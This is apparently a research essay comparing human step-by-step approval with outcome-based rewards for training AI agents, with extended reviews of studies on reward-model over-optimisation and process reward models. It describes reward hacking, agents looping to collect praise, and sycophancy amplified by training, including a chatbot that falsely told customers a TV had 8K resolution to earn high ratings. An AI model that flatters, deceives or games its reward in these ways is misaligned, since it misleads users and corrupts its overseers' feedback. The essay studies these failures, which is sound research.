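People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. In the classic experiments, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), participants read about decisions by doctors, patients and gamblers, learned the outcomes and rated the thinking behind the decisions. In one case, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. Participants had all the information the surgeon had, so they learned nothing new about the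 quality of the decision from whether the man lived or died. They still rated the decision more highly when he survived, even though those who were asked thought that outcomes shouldn't count.

The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692, confirmed the effect.

Knowing an action's result also affects how professionals judge it in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points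 when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

These results support Farquhar and colleagues' rule that approvers should not see an action's results. If the nutrition scientist scores plans after reading the replications, an unlucky failure will lower the score of a good plan, just as it would with an outcome reward. The bias also casts some doubt on the reviews of hospital deaths, because those reviewers knew every patient had died.

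However, it is sometimes right to revise a score after seeing the outcome. Suppose an approver can't tell whether a plan has a 20% or a 60% chance of success and considers both equally likely. If the score is the plan's estimated chance of success, it should be 0.40 before the result, 0.50 after a success and 0.33 after a failure. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving participants all the relevant facts, but real approvers often know less about a step than the agent that took it. Developers can ask for a score first and show the result afterwards, so that approvers learn from the result without changing the score that the agent receives.

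### Move 37 and the judgment of Go players

Chess and Go players are very well placed to develop good judgment because they play thousands of games with clear results against opponents who punish mistakes. Much of their skill is the ability to evaluate moves quickly. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) reports that results in games with only five minutes per player explained up to 81% of the differences in players' overall ratings. Players can't calculate far ahead in so little time, so the strong ones must be able to see which moves are promising.

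This shows that strong players judge moves better than weak players. People learned how close strong players come to the best possible judgment only when computers overtook them. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played the professional Lee Sedol in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally have chosen the third or fourth. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance of a person choosing it at about 1 in 10,000. The program won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

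AlphaGo chose its moves by combining a search through possible continuations with a value model trained on 30 million positions from games the program played against itself. A panel of professionals in 2016 would probably have given move 37 a low score, and an agent trained only on their approval would have learned to avoid it.

Professional Go players had misjudged common moves, not just one famous move. For example, they had long taught that invading a corner at the point on the third line from each edge was a poor choice early in the game, because it gave the opponent too much influence elsewhere. Professionals widely adopted this invasion after Go programs began playing it. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between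 1950 and 2021. The quality of the professionals' decisions changed little for decades, then improved after superhuman programs became available. Players also began to try more new moves.

The professionals were evidently able to judge better, but decades of their own games hadn't taught them to. Football coaches have changed in a similar way, and now go for it on fourth down much more often than they did when Romer wrote.

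### Predicting which research will work

Researchers are reasonably good at predicting which published findings will hold up. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers bet on whether 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. About half did, and the market prices predicted the right result 73% of the time. A simple average of survey answers correlated with the results almost as strongly as the prices did (0.56 versus 0.58), so the nutrition scientist's task isn't hopeless, at least for a group of scientists.

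But these forecasters already knew the original result, including how strong the evidence for it was. Choosing between studies that nobody has run is harder. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average of their forecasts was close to the truth and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. The academics predicted the amounts better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives, and an approver choosing between actions needs the ranking.

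Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, tested 54 programmes for encouraging exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Independent judges, including experts, failed to predict which programmes would work best.

Language models have begun to compete with experts at predicting results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results*, showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's summary, one with the real results and one with altered results. The models identified the real version 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%.

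In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied a choice closer to the approver's. Experts and models predicted which of two ideas for solving the same AI research problem would perform better. On ideas about language processing, experts were right 49% of the time, about chance. The researchers also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding papers. It was right 64% of the time on these ideas and 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs. Leading models of early 2025 without this training did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. Training on known outcomes, more than general ability, seems to explain the trained model's accuracy.

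The trained model was less accurate on unpublished ideas, at 64%. The experts compared only ideas that had been good enough to publish, and they might well have recognised a hopeless idea if they had been shown one.

Experts' errors can also depend on who had the idea. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out ideas from either experts or a language model. In an earlier study, reviewers who read only the proposals had rated the model's ideas as more novel. After the experiments, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared. If approvers had rewarded the model for its proposals, they would have trained it to write ideas that sounded better than they were.

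### Why do some ratings hold up?

Experts do not always predict immediate effects better than distant ones. The panel on neck surgery was right about strokes that might have occurred years later, and the teaching raters were wrong about tests at the end of the same school year. The surgeons and coaches do fit the pattern. The surgeons' ratings predicted complications but not weight loss, and the coaches seem to have ignored what a failed attempt does to the opponent's next possession.

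The neck-surgery panel had an advantage over the others because its members reviewed the existing research before rating anything, and those studies already contained much of the long-run judgment they needed. A nutrition scientist who prefers 400 participants to 40 can similarly rely on statistical theory, which shows that larger samples give more precise results. A scientist choosing between two untested hypotheses has much less to draw on, as did the AI researchers who guessed right half the time.

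Practice with feedback, one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, isn't always enough either. Coaches and Go professionals had plenty of practice and feedback, under stable rules. But a coach who always kicks sees only the results of kicking. A Go player who believes that an early corner invasion is bad rarely plays one, so rarely learns that it works. Experience corrects people's estimates of the actions they take, but a mistaken belief about other actions can last a whole career, or generations if everyone in the profession shares it.

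Accuracy also depends on how much the options differ. Raters could distinguish surgeons whose complication rates were 5% and 15%, but they had little success with the safer sleeve operation. An approver may therefore be good at rejecting a study that can't answer its research question but bad at choosing between two sound designs. As training removes the worst plans, more of the remaining choices will be between sound designs.

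## Do human step labels train AI better than learned value estimates?

People who train an agent with praise and criticism often have little more than two buttons and no clear question to answer, so researchers first had to find out what their feedback means. Researchers have since compared AI systems trained on human labels with systems trained on automatic estimates, mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

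### What people express when they reward an action

Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) presents TAMER, an early system for learning from human reward. A person watches an agent and rewards or punishes what it does. TAMER fits a model that predicts the person's reward for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, TAMER gives no weight to later rewards because the trainer already has an action's long-term effects in mind. The reward is therefore a full judgment of the action, and adding later rewards would count those effects twice.

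In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents that count later rewards as well as immediate ones. People tend to give more positive reward than negative, so these agents can fall into what they call positive circuits, where an agent keeps collecting praise instead of finishing the task.

Suppose a scientist gives an agent 0.2 for each sensible revision of a study plan and 1 for submitting it. With a discount factor of 0.9, two revisions and a submission are worth 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.19, but endless revision is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent never submits. With a discount factor of 0.5, two revisions and a submission are worth 0.55 and endless revision is worth 0.40, so the agent submits. An agent that ignores all later rewards submits as soon as it can, because 1 is more than 0.2.

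MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action on its own or against the agent's usual behaviour. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers scored each move on a slider from −50 to 50.

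| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average score for the first move of the detour |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen the dog behave worse praised its detour, and people who had seen it behave the same or better criticised it. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage function is a good model of human feedback. The match is only rough, because a dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero but got the lowest average score. The workers seem to have judged the detour both against the dog's habits and on its own merits.

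If feedback does follow the advantage, the right score for an action changes as the agent learns. Suppose a medium-sized nutrition study would succeed 40% of the time. While the agent prefers small studies and succeeds 30% of the time, choosing the medium study has an advantage of +0.10. Once the agent chooses the large study nine times in ten and succeeds 56% of the time, choosing the medium study has an advantage of −0.16. A scientist might therefore praise the medium study early in training and criticise it later, even though they think it is just as likely to succeed as before.

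MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm treats each score as an estimate of the current advantage and adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the person's reward. If the scores equal the advantage, COACH converges to behaviour that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant, E-COACH, also converges under this kind of feedback.

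One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot tended to forget what it had learned. In one scenario, the trainer gave it many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then later a single reward for doing the same. Under TAMER, the single reward counted as a lower score for staying still, and the robot drove off. The trainer knew both algorithms well, so the demonstration doesn't show how well an ordinary user would do. But developers who reuse old approval scores could have the same problem. Asking people to estimate a plan's chance of success avoids part of this problem, because that chance doesn't depend on how often the agent picks the plan.

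### Why treating feedback as reward can cause loops

Many systems learn from people who compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip that collected more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people prefer the clip with the better decisions. For example, two agents may each lose two points for time, while one heads straight for the goal and the other wanders away from it. Their rewards are equal, but most people would choose the clip of the first agent.

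On this account, a model fitted to comparisons learns the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action. If the model is exact, developers who mistake it for a reward do no harm, because no loop of actions can earn a positive total reward. The agent also learns faster, because the reward for each action already reflects its long-term effects.

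Comparing two clips of equal length reveals only the difference between their total scores, so a model fits the data equally well if every score is 0.1 too high. The best action, which should score 0, then scores +0.1 at every step, and an agent that maximizes its total score over time gains by never finishing the task. If every score is 0.1 too low, that agent gains by ending the task as fast as possible, even badly. Neither error affects an agent that takes the action with the highest score now.

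Knox and colleagues compared far-sighted and short-sighted use of the same learned scores in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total score and whether doing the task well involved finishing it. A program that followed their theory supplied the preferences, so the experiment supports their account of loops but does not test their account of human preferences. Their evidence for the latter is their earlier work, in which the advantage model fitted real human preferences better than the reward model did.

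Standard chatbot training avoids these loops because it counts only the rating of the current reply. Knox and colleagues think this is why the method works so well even though it relies on a doubtful theory of what people mean by their ratings.

### Labels from people and labels from rollouts

A person's feedback on a step therefore resembles a learned value model's estimate, and developers can compare the accuracy of the two. They have done this mainly with process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution.

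Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) developed such models for mathematics. Lightman's team hired people to label individual steps and published the labels as the PRM800K dataset. The team showed that a model trained on step labels picked the best of many solutions much more reliably than one trained only on final answers, as *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

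Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a method called Math-Shepherd uses rollouts instead. A language model completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how many completions reach the known answer. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label and a third, in which a large language model judged each step. They trained the same type of model on each kind of label and gave each trained model two tests. In the first, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The F1 score for this test is high only if the model both locates errors and reports none in correct solutions. In the second, the model had to pick the best of eight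 solutions to a problem, and the score is the percentage of picks with the right final answer.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding errors (average F1) | Choosing the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
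| Majority vote, with no reward model | – | – | 66.2 |

Training on the human labels worked much better for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset, and slightly worse for choosing answers. None of the models chose answers as well as a simple majority vote among the eight solutions. The judge and the larger set of rollouts labelled the same solutions, so those two rows differ only in the labels. The human labels covered different solutions, all to problems from one collection, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

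### Why the ranking reverses

PRM800K's labellers judged whether a step was correct, while rollouts estimate whether a particular model will succeed from that step. Rollouts can therefore give a high score to a wrong step if the model later corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer, or a low score to a correct step if the model then fails to finish the solution.

Both errors depend on the difficulty of the problem. Zhang and colleagues counted a step as correct if at least one of eight completions succeeded. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finishing a hard problem from a correct step. All eight completions then fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so nearly half of such steps get the wrong label. With a 50% chance, fewer than one in 200 do. The results follow this pattern:

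| Labels | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) | Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |

On the easiest problems, the model trained on rollout labels was the best at finding errors. On OlympiadBench, it wrongly flagged errors in more than half of the correct solutions, while the model trained on human labels accepted 87% of them.

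The second test favours rollouts because it scores only final answers. A solution can contain a false step and still reach the correct answer, and a model that rejects the solution because of that step loses a point. Among 521 such solutions, the model trained on human labels found the error in about 33%, compared with about 4% for a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

The second test also puts rollouts at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. That makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct, but an estimate of eventual success already accounts for all the steps so far. The nutrition run with predicted chances of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40 would get 0.11, although its latest estimate is 0.40. Models trained on rollouts were much better at choosing solutions when the researchers used only the last score, so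 65.9 probably understates their performance.

### How much foresight did the labellers need?

Setlur and colleagues describe the PRM800K labels as placing correct steps above incorrect and irrelevant ones. A labeller can check a line of algebra without predicting anything. Recognising an irrelevant step takes some sense of where the solution is going, but much less than estimating the solution's chance of success. The gap between 56.5 and 40.1 therefore shows that people check mathematics better than rollouts do, but provides very little evidence about their foresight.

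Choosing the best of eight solutions doesn't test foresight either, since all eight are already complete. Scoring unfinished solutions is a better test. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained one model to give separate scores for the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of eventual success. In a preliminary test on step errors, a model that scored only correctness was better at detecting early mistakes, while one that scored only the chance of success was better at detecting late ones.

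Chen and colleagues then used the sum of the two scores to guide a search, in which a language model wrote several partial solutions and only the most promising were kept. On a standard set of 500 problems, the combined score led to the right answer 3.8 percentage points more often than the correctness score alone. A step's correctness therefore helps in deciding whether to continue from it, but leaves out other useful information. A language model supplied the correctness labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well human labels would have worked.

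### Rewarding progress

Step rewards built from rollouts at first improved on outcome-based reward models by only 1–2%, according to Setlur and colleagues. They attribute the small gain to developers rewarding the chance of success itself instead of how much each step changed it.

The chance of success after a step depends on the situation before the step as well as the step itself. Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. In the first, the latest step lowered the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.50. In the second, it raised the chance from 0.25 to 0.45. Ranking by the chance of success keeps the first, even though its latest step did harm. The first is still slightly more likely to succeed, so Setlur and colleagues use both the chance of success and the change in it.

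In reinforcement learning, rewarding each step by the chance of success after it can lead an agent to repeat useless steps. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong model's chance of finishing from them, the agent learned only to rephrase the question, because the strong model could still solve it after each rephrasing. If the reward were the change in the chance of success, rephrasing would get no reward because it leaves that chance the same.

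Measuring progress by the agent's own chance of success doesn't help, though, because ordinary outcome training already gives each step that credit on average. This is why Setlur and colleagues measured progress by a second model's chance of success. They usually chose one that makes K attempts and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose the agent would succeed 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another:

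| Attempts (K) | Chance of success after the weaker step | Chance of success after the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts double the gap, and 32 almost eliminate it. Four also worked best when Setlur and colleagues compared different values in a search.

During training, each step's score was Qπ(s,a) + αAμ(s,a), where Qπ is the agent's own chance of success after the step, Aμ is the advantage measured by the second model, and α sets the weight of that advantage. Training on this score raised accuracy by more than 7% compared with training on an outcome reward model alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training data. A model with 2 billion parameters measured progress best, even for an agent with 9 billion.

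Unlike in reward shaping, each step keeps its own bonus, so a second model could mislead the agent if it ranked steps very differently from how the agent's own chances of success would rank them. Setlur and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the guaranteed improvement grows with how sharply the second model distinguishes between the agent's steps and shrinks as the two disagree about which steps are good.

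In principle, a human approver could replace the second model by predicting how things would go if they took over, but Setlur and colleagues tested only language models in this role.

### Repairing the automatic labels

Zhang and colleagues cleaned rollout labels by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filter removed about 60% of the 860,000 samples, and a model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The filter works because the judge and the rollouts tend to fail for different reasons. The judge may overlook a subtle error that ruins every completion, while rollouts may miss an obvious error because the completions repaired it.

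They then collected 3 million samples and filtered them down to 1.5 million. They found that yes-or-no labels worked better than the share of successful completions, and that the best rule was the most lenient one, which accepts a step if any completion succeeds. Both choices discard most of the information rollouts provide about the chance of success. That makes sense when the aim is to find errors, but an approver needs that information.

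*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the completions. Larger models did not produce better labels, perhaps because a more capable model corrects more of the mistakes in the steps it is given. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter model matched the human labels 63% of the time, while those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model matched 66% of the time.

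Xie and colleagues used a language model to look for completions that succeeded only by correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. That raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. Next, they trained a reward model on the corrected labels, replaced any label that conflicted strongly with the model's predictions, and trained again. This second stage can remove scattered errors, but it could also entrench a mistake that the model makes consistently.

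*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrected for the ability of the model that writes the completions. It estimated how often the model solves the problem from the beginning, divided the model's success rate after each step by that figure, and capped the result at 1. If a model solves a problem half the time and succeeds 45% of the time after a certain step, the step gets 0.90 instead of 0.45. A weak model and a strong one can then produce similar labels for the same step. The division also brings the label closer to measuring progress since the start of the problem, rather than only the chance of success after the step.

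Xiong and colleagues changed the judge as well as the labels. Their judge writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict matches a label from 16 rollouts. The best labels recorded whether a step had made enough progress. The judge trained on them scored 61.9 on the error-finding test, compared with 53.8 for labels based only on whether any rollout succeeded. This difference appeared with a 7-billion-parameter model but not with a smaller one.

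| Method | Main change | Finding errors before | Finding errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Consensus filter and more data | 40.1 | 73.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | Discount self-corrected mistakes, then relabel | 30.4 | 57.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | Adjust for the model's ability | 19.9 | 59.1 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Judge reasons before its verdict | 39.7 | 61.9 |

The teams started from different models, so the table doesn't rank the methods. But all four scored above the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels, and none of them collected new human labels for training. Extra data can't explain all of this, because Xie and colleagues used 128,000 solutions and Ding and colleagues at most 197,000 samples. The test still relies on people, since it measures agreement with human judgments of where the first error is.

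Better step judgments also led to better answers. Xiong and colleagues had a language model write a solution one section at a time and rewrite any section the judge rejected, up to five times. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. The labels were made without people, but the rollouts for the larger model still took about two weeks on eight specialised processors.

### Does outcome training already give credit to steps?

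Some developers train only on final results, without step labels, often using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one question, scores each by its result, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This appears to give every word of an answer the same credit.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when several answers begin with the same words, GRPO has, under mild assumptions, exactly the same effect as rewarding the shared opening with the average result of those answers. Each answer makes the opening more or less likely according to its own result, and these effects add up. The average estimates the opening's value from a few rollouts and requires no extra computation.

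It also exposes a flaw in the standard method, which counts an opening once for every answer that shares it. Suppose six answers score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The group averages 0.42, but those three average 0.33, so training makes the opening less likely even though the best answer starts with it. Training also applies this adjustment three times, once for each answer that contains the opening. Sullivan and Koller divide the adjustment by the number of answers that share the opening. The averages stay the same, but common openings no longer get extra weight. On five mathematics tests, with two small models and two training settings, their version beat the standard one in 15 of 20 comparisons.

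In the paper's training runs with groups of six answers, 99.8% of groups had at least two answers that began the same way, though sharing only the first word would count. The shared parts did grow during training, as the model's approach to solving problems became more consistent. A better reason for caution is that the hidden step credit is very noisy, because it comes from averages over two or three answers.

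### Proof checkers and long agent tasks

In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can test whether every step is correct, so developers need neither people nor rollouts for that. But the checker doesn't measure whether a valid step brings the proof closer to completion. An agent could add zero to both sides of an equation indefinitely, and every step would pass. Labellers would therefore only need to predict which valid steps will help, which PRM800K hardly tested.

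Long agent tasks also pose a problem because the runs soon diverge. Two attempts to fix the same program may open the same file first, but after a few different commands, each is in a situation no other run has reached. The hidden credit that Sullivan and Koller describe then covers only the first few steps, and every later step is credited with the result of the whole run.

Developers can create the overlap deliberately. Sullivan and Koller cite two methods from 2025 that do more than compare whole runs. Feng and colleagues also compare individual steps, and Ji and colleagues branch runs into a tree so that several share each early step. SCALE, the value model that gives less weight to its own unreliable predictions, is another approach to the same problem. All of these methods need many finished runs, so they suit software much better than nutrition studies.

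For the nutrition agent, a scientist's scores may be the only affordable step labels. Results from human labels in mathematics are a poor guide to how accurate those scores would be, because the labellers were checking work that had already been written.

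## What happens when a system is trained to win approval?

Suppose a nutrition scientist's scores correlate at 0.4 with the true value of ordinary study plans. That would be a good result, since experts' hiring judgments correlated at only 0.28 with job performance. But an agent in training soon stops writing ordinary plans and writes more and more of the plans the scientist scores highly, which are the ones the scientist is most likely to have overrated.

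### Choosing the best of 100

If scores and true values both follow bell curves, the best-scored of 100 random plans will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.4, a plan's true value, also measured in standard deviations from the mean, is on average 0.4 times its score, so the winner's true value is about 1.0. The other 1.5 is error, since the plan came first partly because it was good and partly because the scientist happened to overrate it.

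This selection effect is disappointing but harmless. The winner is still much better than a random plan, and choosing from more plans produces a better winner.

The scientist will have more trouble comparing the top-scored plans with each other. Among the top 1%, the correlation between score and true value is only 0.13, because the scores are nearly equal but the scientist's errors are as large as on other plans. An agent late in training writes mostly plans like these, so a correlation of 0.4 on ordinary plans overstates how well the scientist can choose between the agent's plans.

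The effect stops being harmless if a few plans fool the scientist badly. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a trick that gets a score of 5 but has a true value of −2. Over all plans, the correlation barely changes, from 0.40 to 0.38. The result of choosing the best-scored plan changes a great deal:

| Plans to choose from | True value of the winner, no tricks | True value of the winner, one trick per 1,000 plans |
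|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | −2.0 |

The scientist will rarely see a trick among ten plans, but will almost always choose a trick from among 10,000. Training is worse than a single choice because an agent that finds a trick once learns to repeat it.

### Over-optimised reward models

Chatbot developers usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and train the chatbot on the model's scores, rather than having people score every answer.

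In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a chatbot is heavily optimised to score well on a learned reward model. A separate, fixed reward model stood in for the human judges, so the researchers could always look up the "true" score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the true score first rose with the square root of the distance the chatbot had moved from its original behaviour, then levelled off or fell. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a gap between the learned model's score and the true score, both when the researchers used reinforcement learning and when they picked the highest-scoring of many answers. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slowed the problem, but each round helped less than the one before, according to *Reward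 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Aouad and colleagues studied how much the amount of data matters. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true judge and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each smaller model to choose from up to 8,192 answers per question. The largest gain in the true judge's score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

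Their theory treats training as a choice among random options, much like the scientist's choice among 100 plans. It sets two limits on the true gain, and the lower one applies:

- σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of true values and K measures how far training has moved the system from its original behaviour. Choosing the best of 100 gives K = 3.6 and a limit of 2.7 standard deviations, slightly above the 2.5 that a perfect judge would achieve.
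- σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

Once K exceeds what the comparisons can support, further training can't add true value, but it can still exploit errors in the reward model. Aouad and colleagues also added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the gain still grew roughly as before. This fits the earlier finding that training averages out random errors but preserves shared ones. Both experiments used models in place of people, so they show how reward models fail under optimization, not how quickly human judgment fails.

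### Flattery

A reward model learns people's weaknesses along with their preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

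The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot agree more often on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

A short calculation shows how strong this can be. In an idealised version of chatbot training, each answer's probability grows in proportion to e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With β = 2, each agreeing answer gains a factor of e² = 7.4 over a correction, so the new rate of agreement is

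0.2 × 7.4 / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8) = 65%.

A chatbot that starts at 1% would reach only 7%. Training amplifies a tendency the system already has, so it does the least damage where the system was already confident of the truth.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people reward flattery most when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in a flattering answer. If this is right, a scientist who proposed a hypothesis is a poor choice to approve the plan for testing it.

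OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI had made several changes to the training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces part of OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

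The warning signs before release came from some expert testers, who felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off. Their impressions were vague, but the model had not been trained to please them. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users of Anthropic's Claude also seem to like some conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them, for example by distorting their value judgments or actions. Ratings were lower when users seemed to have already acted on a distorted judgment, and those conversations often contained signs of regret. The comparison is limited because people rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated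 a more cautious answer. But it suggests that people judge advice better after seeing its consequences.

### Ratings before and after the result

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method. A chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The customer wants the cheapest one that meets a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a full table of features, but the customer has to ask about them.

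The researchers trained one set of chatbots on a form of foresight approval, the ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. They trained another set on ratings given after the customers learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement. A large language model played the customers and simulated the results.

True utility is −1 if the product fails the requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. If the product meets the requirement, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one set of simulations, training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a true utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18).

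In one example, the first kind of chatbot told the customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the table didn't specify its resolution. The second kind correctly recommended a $1,438 model. The customer's rating of the first chatbot was based on a false belief the chatbot had given them, not just on a taste for agreement.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each of them to one of two finished chatbots:

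| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

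The study also shows that training a chatbot can make people's judgments of it invalid. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not among those who used the other chatbot. Both groups came from the same pool and used the same five-point scale, so the difference came from the chatbot.

However, none of the training feedback came from people. People only tested finished chatbots, in ten scenarios with prepared answers, for about five minutes each. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as most people did in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but ten is a small sample. The setting was also unusually favourable to deception, because customers could not check a claim before paying.

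### Would seeing results bring reward hacking back?

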